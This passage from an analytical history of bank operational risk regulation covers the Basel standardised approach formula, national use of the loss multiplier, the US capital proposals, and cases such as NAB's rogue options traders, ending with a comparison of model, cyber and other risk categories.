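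Capital is useful only if the bank has it before the loss, but this requirement is lowest while the bank is misbehaving and highest after its shareholders have paid for the loss.

The effect lasted a long time in the United States. At the end of 2019, operational risk made up 29 per cent of the capital that ten large American banks needed under their own models, while market risk made up 5 per cent. The mortgage settlements explain only part of this, since some banks had newer problems, such as several costly failures at Wells Fargo.

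Requiring a bank to hold more capital after a settlement can still make sense, because managers who tolerated bad lending in one department may be tolerating something else in another. The settlement is a much poorer guide to future losses if the bank has replaced those managers and closed the department. Loss records don't show whether a bank has made these changes, so a model based on them treats both kinds of bank the same way.

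### The case against the AMA

On 4 March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the AMA, along with the simpler methods based on income. The committee said in a press release (Basel Committee, 2016) that modelling operational risk for regulatory purposes was "unduly complex", that it had made banks' risk-weighted assets vary too much, and that some banks had ended up with too little capital. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (Basel Committee, 2016) adds in its summary that the committee had reviewed banks' modelling practices and found that these practices had eroded confidence in capital ratios.

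Supervisors could have fixed either the excessive variation between banks or the shortage of capital without abolishing the models. They could have reduced the variation by making every bank use the same kind of curve, or raised capital by multiplying every bank's result by a fixed number. Some modellers argued for keeping the AMA and standardizing how banks built their models. But none of this would have given supervisors a way to show that a bank's answer was wrong.

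The committee was less strict with other models. Its 2017 reforms let banks keep their own models for much of their lending, but required the total from all internal models to be at least 72.5 per cent of the total from the standard methods. It removed some or all modelling for loans to banks and very large companies and for holdings of shares. One reason it gave was that models can't be reliable where defaults are rare, as they are among large companies. Another was that a bank has an incentive to minimize its risk weights when its own model sets its minimum capital. Both reasons apply more strongly to operational risk, where the losses that matter are rarer than corporate defaults and the bank has more modelling choices to make.

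According to the GAO, American negotiators supported these limits because they wanted banks' figures to be comparable. This was a reversal, since American supervisors had been stricter than most in requiring their largest banks to use the AMA.

Stefan Ingves, who chaired the committee, expected a roughly neutral effect on capital for most banks, but the industry expected increases. One survey suggested that the 2016 version could raise operational risk capital by 75 per cent, according to the Risk.net article *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*. In its comments on the proposal, ORX objected that the largest banks faced the biggest increases, while requirements for the smallest might fall. It also complained that the committee had not explained how it chose the numbers in the formula. ORX represents large banks, but its second complaint was fair. In 2001 the committee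 had at least published the survey behind its 20 per cent figure, though that survey was weak.

### The formula that replaced the models

The final version, from December 2017, starts from a bank's income, as the old basic indicator did. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the text now in force, calculates a "business indicator" by adding the three-year averages of three components: interest, leases and dividends; fees for services; and trading and other financial results. The calculation uses absolute values for net items, so a trading loss of €100 million counts as much as a profit of €100 million. This removes a flaw in the old measure, which made a trading unit look safer when it lost money.

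The bank then takes 12 per cent of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15 per cent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 per cent of anything above that. The sum of these amounts is the business indicator component. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a component of €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million.

The internal loss multiplier then adjusts this for the bank's own history. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, and the capital charge is:

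Business indicator component × ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the bracket comes to exactly e, its logarithm is 1, and the bank's history makes no difference. For the bank with a component of €270 million, that happens when its losses average €18 million a year. If they average €36 million, the loss component is €540 million, twice the business component. Two to the power 0.8 is 1.74, the bracket is 3.46, and its logarithm is 1.24, which gives a charge of about €335 million. Other averages give these results:

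| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €9 million | €135 million | 0.83 | €224 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | €540 million | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €360 million | €5.4 billion | 2.54 | €686 million |

Under the formula, required capital rises slowly with losses, and more slowly as losses grow. Between the second row and the last, losses rise fortyfold and capital only threefold. The bank that loses €9 million a year holds enough capital to cover about 25 average years of losses, while the one that loses €360 million holds less than two years' worth. A bank with no losses must still hold a little over half of the standard charge, which makes sense if its clean record might be luck.

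The €1 billion mortgage settlement shows the same delay as before, in a milder and more predictable form. If the bank's other losses average €18 million a year, the settlement raises its ten-year average to €118 million and its charge from €270 million to about €493 million. The settlement would normally drop out of the average after ten years, whether or not the bank had improved.

A provision is money a bank sets aside for an expected payment. The bank must count a provision as a loss as soon as it books one, so it records some losses sooner. If it sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019, it records a loss of €1 million in 2018 and €200,000 in 2019. The bank still decides when a payment has become likely enough to book, and it may have reasons to wait.

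Banks must still keep loss databases, even though the models have gone. Those with a business indicator above €1 billion need ten years of good loss records, or at least five when they first move to the standardised approach, covering every net loss of €20,000 or more. They must check the records independently, and supervisors should review their quality periodically. A bank whose records fall short cannot use a multiplier below 1, so it must hold capital equal to at least the full business indicator component. Because this rule alone would let a bank with heavy losses avoid a multiplier above 1 by keeping poor records, the committee allows supervisors to impose a higher multiplier on such a bank. The bank must also disclose that its losses were left out of the calculation.

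### Do past losses predict future ones?

The multiplier is justified only if a bank that has lost a lot is likely to lose a lot again. Curti and Migueis, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this on the same 38 banks, using 1,266 quarterly observations. They tried to predict each bank's operational losses in the next quarter, first from its size, income mix, profitability, capital and similar characteristics, and then with its losses over the previous year added.

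The first set of facts explained about 68 per cent of the variation between observations. Adding average past losses raised this to 74 per cent, or to 78 per cent when the number and average size of past losses were used separately. A bank whose average loss was 1 per cent higher could expect losses about 0.5 per cent higher in the next quarter. On that estimate, a bank with twice the average past loss of an otherwise similar bank would lose roughly 40 per cent more.

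The economists argue that past losses predict future ones because both come from slow-changing problems that accounts leave out, such as weak controls and a careless culture. Their results by event type fit this explanation. Past damage to buildings was the weakest predictor, as one would expect if storms and floods cause most of it. After a large system failure, banks tended to have smaller system losses, perhaps because they had spent money on repairs. Past losses also predicted future losses better than the number of operational risk problems that Federal Reserve examiners had open at the bank, and better than an academic index of the quality of its risk management. This is a reason for caution about replacing loss data with an assessment of controls, though examiners may look hardest at banks that have already had trouble.

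The frequency of a bank's losses was generally a better guide than their size, and almost all the information about frequency came from the most recent year. Size was so erratic that it became informative only after two or three years of larger losses. Total losses were informative for up to three years.

The Basel formula makes poor use of these findings. It uses the total amount lost but not the number of losses, so 1,000 losses of €100,000 count the same as one loss of €100 million. It also gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. Curti and Migueis found that past losses help predict unusually bad quarters too, but their 18 years of data cannot show whether past losses predict a one-in-a-thousand year.

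### Which countries switched the multiplier off

Critics of the multiplier say that it is backward-looking, and they won a concession during the negotiations. Risk.net reported from leaked proposals that the committee would let national regulators ignore past losses, which would significantly reduce the expected increases in capital but could put banks in different countries on unequal terms. The 2017 text does allow a regulator to set the multiplier at 1 for every bank in its jurisdiction, though the banks must still publish their losses.

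ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* records how regulators have used this freedom:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses affect the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | Not confirmed | Yes |

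Some of the countries that count losses exempt smaller banks or let them choose.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explained its decision in a 2022 consultation. It objected that the formula makes capital rise more and more slowly as losses increase. It argued that the largest losses are rare and unlike one another, so one is generally a poor predictor of the next. It also criticized the ten-year window, because a huge loss near the start of the period could distort the charge long after the bank's business had changed.

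The first of these reasons makes sense only because British supervisors can demand extra capital from individual banks after examining them, which is the method the authority prefers for banks with large losses. Otherwise it would seem an odd reason for setting the multiplier at 1, since capital then does not respond to losses at all. The drawback is that investors can check a formula more easily than a supervisor's judgement. The objection to the ten-year window has better support, because Curti and Migueis found nothing useful in total losses beyond three years. A shorter window, or one that gave recent years more weight, would meet that objection without discarding the losses, although the charge would then vary more from year to year.

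The committee wanted a single method so that outsiders could compare banks, but the national option has undone part of that. Ignoring smaller differences in national rules, the bank in the example with losses of €36 million a year needs about €335 million of capital in Switzerland and €270 million in Britain. With losses of €9 million, it needs €224 million in Switzerland and still €270 million in Britain. Banks with high losses therefore need less capital in Britain than in Switzerland, while banks with low losses need more. This brings back, on a small scale, the unequal terms that the 1988 accord set out to reduce.

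### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

American regulators took the longest to decide. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed applying the new charge to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a comparison of the American proposals by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the multiplier could not go below 1. A bank's loss history could therefore raise its charge but never lower it. The agencies estimated that the whole package, which also covered credit and market risk, would raise the best-quality capital required of the largest bank groups by 19 per cent.

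Banks strongly opposed the proposal, and some regulators had dissented from it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would no longer adjust the charge for a bank's loss history. ORX notes that banks would still have had to record descriptive information about losses above $20,000.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and published another. The new proposal would drop internal models for operational risk and eliminate the multiplier, so a bank's past losses would not raise or lower its charge. The charge would depend on a three-year average of business volume. Income from investment management, investment services and some treasury services would get a 70 per cent discount, because the agencies consider that these businesses have historically had lower operational risk. Regulators would therefore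 still use loss history to favour some types of business, but not to distinguish careful banks from careless ones in the same business.

Only the largest or most international banks would have to use this method. For the others, the agencies propose to add a margin for operational risk to the weights on loans, which is 5 percentage points for most mortgages. Goodhart asked in 2001 for regulators to be open about any add-on they wanted, and the proposal would make the add-on explicit for smaller American banks.

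The proposal's effect on capital depends on which current rule it is compared with. Debevoise (2026), another law firm, reproduced the agencies' estimates for the nine bank groups that would have to use the new method. These groups' operational risk-weighted assets are $1,745 billion under their own models and would be $927 billion under the proposal. At 8 per cent, their capital for operational risk would fall from about $140 billion to $74 billion.

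But the models don't usually decide how much capital these banks need. Each bank calculates its ratio with and without them and has to meet the stricter result. The calculation without models has no separate charge for operational risk but weights loans more heavily, and across the nine groups it gives the larger total. The annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates banks' losses in a severe recession, also add some capital for operational losses. So although the proposal would nearly halve the figure the models produce, the agencies expect the best-quality capital required for operational risk to rise by about 15 per cent, from $113 billion to $130 billion. That estimate takes these other requirements into account, along with planned changes to the tests and to the surcharge on the largest banks.

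Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve should finalize the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026), an investor newsletter, cites an official notice of a vote scheduled for 10 December. As of 6 December, the Federal Reserve had not adopted the rules, and the largest American banks still had to calculate operational risk capital with their own models, nine years after the Basel Committee agreed to abolish them.

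## What operational risk management changed inside banks

Besides capital models for operational risk, banks set up routines for finding weaknesses before they caused losses and for telling directors about them. These routines continued where regulators withdrew the models. Thirlwell, the first chairman of the GOLD loss database, described the main ones in a winter 2010 article for the Association of Corporate Treasurers. Banks recorded losses, assessed their own risks and controls, monitored indicators and worked through scenarios. Thirlwell complained that Basel II had led many banks to spend their time measuring operational risk to extraordinary levels of confidence instead of managing it.

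### Self-assessment, indicators and the three lines of defence

In a risk and control self-assessment, the people who run a department list what could go wrong and estimate how often each failure would happen and what it would cost. They first assume the controls fail, which gives the gross risk, and then assume they work, which gives the net risk.

Suppose a payments department expects to make 40 duplicate payments a year of €80,000 each if nobody checks for them. The gross risk is €3.2 million a year. Software catches 38 of the duplicates, so the net risk is €160,000. If the bank also pays a clerk €200,000 a year to recheck everything, and the clerk catches one of the remaining two, the clerk saves the bank only €80,000. Thirlwell thought banks too often kept controls that cost more than they were worth, and that a good assessment would let them move the money elsewhere.

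The obvious weakness is that the department supplies the estimates itself. At Barings in Singapore, Nick Leeson would have filled in the form while he was hiding the trading losses that bankrupted the bank.

A key risk indicator is a figure that should worsen before losses rise, such as the number of unconfirmed trades or breaches of trading limits. The bank sets a threshold for each indicator, and if the figure crosses it, somebody has to explain why. The thresholds should reflect the board's risk appetite, meaning how much risk the directors are willing to accept.

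Thirlwell also wanted banks to record operational gains. If a trader types the wrong number into an order, the mistake may make money or lose it, and the faulty control is the same either way. He reckoned that a trading room should have as many gains of this kind as losses.

Banks usually divide the work among three lines of defence. Business units take risks and have to control them. A separate risk department sets limits and methods and challenges the business units' figures. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The model has spread beyond commercial banks. The Reserve Bank of Australia uses a version for its own risks, the "three lines of accountability", according to its *Risk Management Policy* (2025).

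A chief risk officer normally runs the risk department and reports to a committee of directors. *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time*, a study of 15 international banks in the year before the financial crisis, found that more than half of their chief risk officers were frequently involved in decisions about the whole firm's strategy. But the investment bank Merrill Lynch, one of the crisis's casualties, had no chief risk officer (Mikes, 2011, *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*).

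### From a trading desk in Australia to the board

In January 2004 National Australia Bank announced a large loss on currency options, which give the buyer the right to exchange currencies at a set price. *Corporate Governance And Fraud* (Weston, 2007) follows the case from the trading desk upwards.

Since at least September 2001, the traders had been hiding losses by moving profits and losses from one day to another, a practice they called "smoothing". They exploited a one-hour gap in the computer system at the end of the day, entering false details when the back office told them it was about to start processing. In 2003 they also began to create and then remove internal currency trades that recorded a profit for their desk and no matching loss elsewhere in the bank. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) later identified 467 false trades from that year.

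In October 2003 junior back-office staff at National Australia Bank (NAB) stopped checking internal option trades. According to the trade press article *Learning lessons from NAB*, they had taken a trader's email to mean that they no longer needed to, and their managers did not know the checks had stopped. The traders noticed and booked 78 false options. Meanwhile they were betting that the US dollar would recover, but it kept falling. NAB put the loss at A$180 million on 13 January 2004 and at A$360 million two weeks later.

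The bank's controls had found the weaknesses long before, as Weston's account shows:

| Date | Who raised the problem | What they found | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Internal audit | Unsatisfactory controls over currency options, with five serious issues | Management expected a new computer system to fix several of them |
| December 2001 | Internal audit | Breaches of trading limits on 61 days out of 61, and wrong risk figures | Nobody reported it to the board's main audit committee |
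| January 2002 | KPMG, the external auditor | Four weaknesses, including stress tests that the board never saw | KPMG ranked them as minor |
| January 2003 | APRA, the banking regulator | Lax limits and a culture of ignoring risk policies | The chairman and the head of risk management received it, but management's reply did not go to the board |

The limit breaches were effectively a key risk indicator. NAB set limits on the desk's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose. For three years the risk staff had trouble calculating this figure, and managers regarded it as unreliable. After the bank upgraded the system in October 2003, the figures were consistently above the limits, but managers still dismissed them. An indicator that is always above its threshold can't be used to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. The bank could have made the traders cut their positions, or raised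 the limit and defended the decision. Instead, the head of foreign exchange approved the breaches without any document explaining them.

The risk department also knew about the breaches but did not warn the chief executive, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*. All three lines of defence therefore had the information. The directors had received a long briefing on Allied Irish Banks, where the trader John Rusnak had hidden losses with invented options, and had dismissed the possibility of this happening at NAB.

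Junior employees exposed the four traders, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*. NAB dismissed the traders and their supervisor. The chairman, the chief executive and the head of risk management also left.

### Calling it operational risk

The traders lost the money because they were wrong about the dollar, as Leeson had been wrong about Japanese shares. But when the loss was first announced, an analyst already attributed it to operational risk in a large bank that had grown through mergers. The same analyst, quoted in *NAB to lose up to A$180 million on unauthorised FX options trades*, believed that the bank's controls had caught the trading quickly. People later dropped that belief but continued to describe the loss as operational risk.

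Mahama and Yu Ming (2009), in *Currency options trading practices and the construction and governance of operational risk*, analysed the published texts about the case to see how the label took hold. They found that the media did much to define the risk, and that the argument was largely moral. It created new expectations about how NAB employees should behave and justified particular ways of managing risk. Such texts are better evidence of how people argued in public than of what managers privately believed.

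A loss caused by a rogue trader is easy to classify because someone has broken a rule. Thomson and Jain (2006), in *Corporate Governance Failure And Its Impact On National Australia Bank's Performance*, record that National Australia Bank's (NAB) options loss was "classified as operational risk". They date NAB's governance problems from 2001, when it wrote off A$4.1 billion on HomeSide, its American home loan business, more than eleven times what the traders lost.

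Calling the loss operational also meant that the punishment targeted the bank's controls. Crikey's *Confusing message from Standard & Poors* reports that NAB had been one of a handful of Australian banks whose risk management was considered good enough for the lowest capital requirement on trading. APRA withdrew NAB's permission to use internal models for market risk and ordered it to raise its capital ratio from 9.7 to 10 per cent and keep it there until it had fixed the weaknesses (*NAB releases Apra report*). On the bank's latest figures, that meant about A$740 million of extra capital, twice the loss. APRA did this before Basel II took effect and without a model of operational risk. NAB could get the requirement lifted by improving its controls, a direct incentive that few banks had under the later formulas.

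Some of those involved rejected the official account, including Catherine Walter, who chaired NAB's audit committee. On 3 March 2004, nine days before the bank published PwC's findings, she wrote to the board that it could not present PwC's report to shareholders and regulators as independent. Her letter is in the records of the Parliament of Australia. She had an interest in the matter, since her committee had not received the auditors' warnings. But her complaint raises a fair question about whether an inquiry can be independent when a bank commissions it into its own failure.

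### Risk staff who trust numbers and risk staff who don't

Power came to fear that banks would answer each failure by measuring more things, including some that only judgement could handle. Mikes tested this between 2001 and 2005 by conducting 75 interviews at two large banks, given the false names Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and watching risk staff at work. By 2010, another 53 interviews had followed at five other banks.

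Fraser Bank behaved as Power expected. Its risk staff collected losses carefully, modelled each type of risk, including tax and computer failures, and combined the results into one capital figure, which the bank used to set pay. Goethebank ran similar calculations but treated them as signs of a trend. Its head of operational risk, a career banker, saw no point in quantifying the risk, because when a large loss came, "my figure would be for sure completely wrong". He used the loss database to investigate what had gone wrong, and stayed close to the business units so that they would tell him about near misses. The risk committees of the group's insurance business spent 15 to 30 minutes on figures and 45 to 90 minutes discussing particular dangers.

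Mikes grouped three of the other five banks with Fraser and two with Goethebank. So banks under the same international rules could use numbers very differently, and more measurement was not inevitable. Seven banks are too few to show which attitude is more common, and Mikes did not compare the banks' operational losses.

Even at Fraser, the internal capital charge was partly negotiated, and the department with the largest profits had the strongest position. Economists had hoped that such charges would work like prices. In the 1990s the team that calculated capital concluded that the bank's fastest-growing and most profitable unit needed much more capital. The unit attacked the method and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. After two years of this, he and his team left the bank. His successor, who came from the same unit, brought the powerful departments into a steering group,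 which unanimously approved a method close to the industry average in November 2002.

A similar division exists within banks. Wahlström (2009), in *Risk management versus operational action*, interviewed 25 people at four Swedish banks and found that those who worked on risk measurement generally supported Basel II, while those in operations questioned its usefulness. Wahlström argues that each group accepted information that fitted its existing outlook. Self-interest would also explain the difference, because the new rules gave risk staff more work and operations staff more forms to fill in. *Internal loss data collection implementation*, based on interviews with five operational risk consultants at a financial institution in Britain, reports that the institution developed its operational risk function both to comply with Basel II and because of internal pressure to add value to the business.

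### Small losses are easier to count

Counting incidents draws attention to whatever happens most often. Frauds by outsiders and processing errors made up most of the incidents in the Basel Committee's early loss data, but large American banks later lost far more money through their treatment of customers. A risk committee that set its agenda by the number of incidents would have spent too little time on how the bank treated its customers.

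One chief risk officer Mikes interviewed, at "Bank C," rejected the whole exercise. He compared it to judging a road's safety by the number of deaths on it, which also depends on how fast people drive. "Counting the death toll misses the point," he said. He left operational risk to the staff responsible for quality.

At Bank A, by contrast, the chief risk officer reported to the board on products with enough similar cases for statistics, such as mortgages and loans to small businesses. He left out risks that he could not estimate from recent history, and he did not think it was his job to discuss major changes in the economy with the directors. Bank A suffered significant losses in the financial crisis. Mikes does not show that the omission caused them, but the risk department's detailed monthly reports to the directors covered only ordinary conditions.

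Rare losses may also affect other banks more than common ones do. *How to spot outliers* (2026) summarizes a 2022 study that used supervisors' data on large American banks and found that operational losses increased the risk to the financial system as a whole, with extreme losses driving the effect. In 2001, Goodhart and his colleagues had doubted that operational losses could spread through the system.

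### Paperwork that protects its authors

A risk report can help directors find a problem, and it can also be used later as evidence that somebody did their job. People who expect a regulator to read their reports have reason to be less frank.

In 2018 the accounting firm EY drafted a report that APRA had required on NAB's risk management and culture. A year later the broadcaster Nine News reported, from a whistleblower's documents, that EY had found details of poor systems and governance that did not appear in the report. The New Daily's *Cormann demands explanation from NAB after bombshell revelations* (2019) reported that Australia's finance minister said NAB had to explain itself. The omission remains an allegation, but if it happened, a report meant to inform the regulator left out the information the regulator most needed.

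Some of the distortion happens without anyone hiding anything. The London School of Economics' *Final Risk Culture Report* contrasts "organic" ways of changing how staff think about risk with "engineered" ones. Many people said they preferred the organic approach, but the engineered one was more visible. The researchers also suspected that regulators' demands might overshadow firms' own efforts. A bank can much more easily show a supervisor that staff completed a training course than that a clerk felt able to contradict a trader.

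Describing risk appetite vaguely is also safe for a bank, because nobody can show that it has exceeded a "low" appetite for risk. Sweden's financial regulator found that banks generally had effective processes for operational risk, but that some described their risk appetite in subjective terms and had incomplete or outdated documents on critical processes, according to GRC Report's *Swedish Regulator Says Banks Need to Sharpen Operational Risk Management*.

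### When nobody has to act

When a bank adds people to check a risk, each of them can assume that someone else will deal with it. APRA found that NAB had no formal policy on what should happen after a limit breach, and that it was unclear who could force the traders to reduce their risk.

Mikes's Bank B lost heavily in the crisis. Its director of risk methods said he had neither made nor suggested the decisions that led to the losses, "because it's not my job". It probably wasn't. The bank had separated measuring risk from deciding how much to take, which kept his figures independent but also freed him from responsibility for the result.

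Westpac, Australia's second-largest bank, found the same fault in its own risk governance. Its 93-page review involved its general manager for operational risk, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman and a panel of international experts. The review found "a lack of clarity on accountabilities and consequences", according to Banking Day's *Ad hoc consequences strands Westpac legacy*.

Bank E had a simpler arrangement, in which the risk department had to approve each large loan. Its deputy chief risk officer described turning down an American sugar company with good accounts because it depended on subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. This is only one story, and it reflects well on the person telling it, but an officer who has to approve a loan can't later say that the decision was somebody else's. The drawback is that the officer then has a stake in the loan and is less able to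 judge it independently.

### Forged payslips and sales targets

NAB's second scandal involved customers and came after the bank had had more than ten years to improve its routines. Under its "introducer program", outsiders referred people who wanted home loans. An Australian public inquiry into misconduct by banks heard that about half a dozen branch managers in western Sydney had been gaming the program, allegedly with fake payslips and identity documents and bribes of A$2,800 per customer. Banking Day's *NAB 'syndicate' coordinated mortgage fraud* quotes a whistleblower's report that people were being promoted because they seemed to be "smashing their targets".

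The routines were badly suited to this fraud. The sales figures looked good, so an indicator based on them would have been misleading. A borrower with a forged payslip may also keep up the repayments for years, leaving the bank with no loss to record.

NAB's risk committee discussed the matter with the chief risk officer on 4 November 2015, according to minutes described in Banking Day's *Royal Commission uncovers link to NAB boardroom*. The matter reached the committee faster than in the options case, at least once the bank had begun to investigate. But the bank's witness could not point to any document showing an investigation before October 2015, although whistleblowers had reported the fraud. Banking Day's *NAB flayed for tardy reporting of internal fraud to ASIC* reports that NAB dismissed the first banker on 9 November and wrote to the securities regulator in December. In both scandals,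 the bank learned of the fraud from employees who reported it.

### Do the routines reduce losses?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because frauds that routines prevent do not make the news. Crawford and Nilsson (2018) object that critics such as Power dismissed risk management without detailed case studies of how it affects decisions. They find it implausible that banks would spend so much on risk management with so little effect on strategy. Mikes's interviews partly support them, since risk officers at Goethebank and Bank E clearly influenced decisions, but this does not show that their banks lost less money.

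The effect of operational risk management on losses is difficult to measure because good routines also make loss records more complete. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 errors a year costing €10,000 each, and staff report 60 per cent of them. Its database shows €6 million in losses. After a new programme, it makes 800 errors a year and staff report 90 per cent of them, so the database shows €7.2 million. Recorded losses have risen by 20 per cent even though actual losses have fallen by 20 per cent.

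A fair test would therefore use losses too large to leave out of the accounts. Each bank has few such losses, so the test would have to follow many banks for years. It would also need banks that had adopted the routines for some reason other than recent trouble, such as a rule that applied only to banks above a certain size. Otherwise the banks with the most thorough programmes might be those that had just had a disaster.

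Curti and Migueis came closest to such a test. They found that a bank's past losses predicted its future losses better than an academic index of its risk management did. Either the formal quality of risk management matters less than one would hope, or the index measures it poorly.

Supervisors rate how well banks manage operational risk. In 2024 the American press obtained confidential ratings by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Twenty years after Basel II, the agency had judged operational risk management "weak" or "insufficient" at 11 of the 22 large banks it oversees (Rossi, 2024, *How to Better Manage Operational Risk in Uncertain, Volatile Times*). Its expectations may have risen over that time, particularly on computer security, so the ratings don't prove that banks had got worse.

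Rossi, a former bank regulator who later ran risk management for Citigroup's consumer lending, blames the routines themselves. He thinks the regular assessments have become rote and that managers feel safe because the tools are in place. He believes banks should study drug manufacturers, whose regulators tolerate very little operational failure. Shareholders could not easily press for such a change, because the ratings were confidential until journalists reported them.

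## 2011 to 2026: model, cyber, climate and reputational risk follow different paths

In 1995 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reorganized its bank examinations around nine kinds of risk, including reputation risk and "transaction risk", which it later renamed operational risk. Today the largest American banks must hold capital against operational risk, but OCC examiners are not allowed to criticize a bank over reputation risk.

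Operational risk had a famous disaster, eager consultants and a definition borrowed from the industry. Categories that failed may have had them too, so studying operational risk alone can't show whether these features made it succeed. Comparing it with less successful categories partly corrects for this selection bias. The scores below rate each category in the United States in December 2026 against the six markers of an institutionalized category. Several of the scores are debatable.

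| Marker | Operational | Model | Cyber | Climate | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes | Yes, in the rule that bans it |
| Owner | Head of operational risk | Validation team | Head of information security | Varies | No obvious one |
| Data | Loss databases | Lists of models | Incomplete incident reports | Emissions and forecasts | None comparable |
| Standard | Capital rules | Guidance without penalties | Disclosure rules | Federal rule never took effect | Withdrawn |
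| Price or penalty | Capital charge | None of its own | Insurance premiums | None | None |
| Outside checking | Supervisors | Supervisors, less than before | Insurers and, for banks, supervisors | None required | Regulators have barred themselves |

### Model risk

Banks use models to estimate things like the value of a bond or the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or a sound one is misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. Supervisors expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and to have people independent of the developers validate them, most thoroughly where a model mattered most. Unlike the internal auditors at Barings, the validators were also to have enough influence to get changes made, which the agencies called "effective challenge".

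Supervisors never set a separate capital charge for model risk. It would have been hard to calculate, because banks rarely record a loss from a faulty model as a model loss. If a model overvalues a bank's bonds, the bank books a market loss when it sells them, or possibly an operational one. Banks therefore had long lists of models but no comparable record of the losses that faulty ones had caused. The pressure to comply came from examiners, who could tell a bank to improve its validation.

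In April 2026 the agencies removed most of that pressure. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, still recommends inventories, validation and effective challenge. But supervisors will no longer criticize a bank for departing from the guidance unless the bank's handling of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They now judge validation by its rigor, regardless of where the validators work in the organization, and accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it.

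The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC added in its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI. A commentator in American Banker agreed that SR 11-7 did not suit language models but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place. The commentator expected examiners to keep asking questions, and pointed out that Congress's auditors had found SR 11-7 was effectively a rule, although the agencies had called it guidance.

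The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The framework has a section on extending model risk management (OCC, 2026). However, examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category or require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A regulator can thus deal with a new technology by adding to existing categories. Banks then avoid setting up another department, but no one person has to answer for AI across the bank.

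### Cyber risk

Companies can count cyber incidents more easily than model errors, because a stolen database or a ransom payment has a date and usually a cost. American lawmakers have tried to make companies report these incidents. CIRCIA, a law signed in March 2022, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

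Companies do not have to comply with the reporting duty until CISA finalizes a rule, and CISA has repeatedly been late. Congress's timetable implied a final rule by autumn 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA then aimed for September 2026, Nextgov reported in *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). On 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and more than four and a half years had passed since Congress created the duty.

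The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, moved faster. Rules it adopted in July 2023 require companies to report cyber incidents that are material, meaning important to investors, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Both Republican commissioners at the time objected, according to LexBlog. From December 2023 to early 2025, 54 companies made 80 filings about cyber incidents, according to the compliance website compliancehub.wiki. Only 26 of the filings used the heading for material incidents. Companies could use other headings to disclose an attack without conceding that it was material, so the number of "material" incidents depends partly on how their lawyers interpret that word.

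In April 2026 five bank trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow both requirements. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) gives their case at length. According to the summary on freewritings.law, they argued that the annual report on cyber risk management gives too much weight to one risk, and that no other risk has its own disclosure requirement. The second claim is wrong, because the SEC has required larger companies to report separately on market risk since the late 1990s. But the banks had a practical reason to object, since they already report cyber incidents to their supervisors, who count cybersecurity as part of operational risk. They therefore gain less from a separate category than a retailer's investors do.

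Insurers price cyber risk, and they can charge a company more if it has poor backups or passwords, which is what Calomiris and Herring wanted insurers to do for operational risk. But cyber losses can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies and expects 20 of them a year to suffer an attack costing $1 million. It needs an annual premium of $20,000 from each, before its own costs and profit. If one piece of malware then hits 300 of them, the insurer owes $300 million, or 15 years of premiums. It can learn almost nothing about how likely that is from a few years of ordinary claims, so its premiums are based on thin evidence, as the early capital charge for operational risk was.

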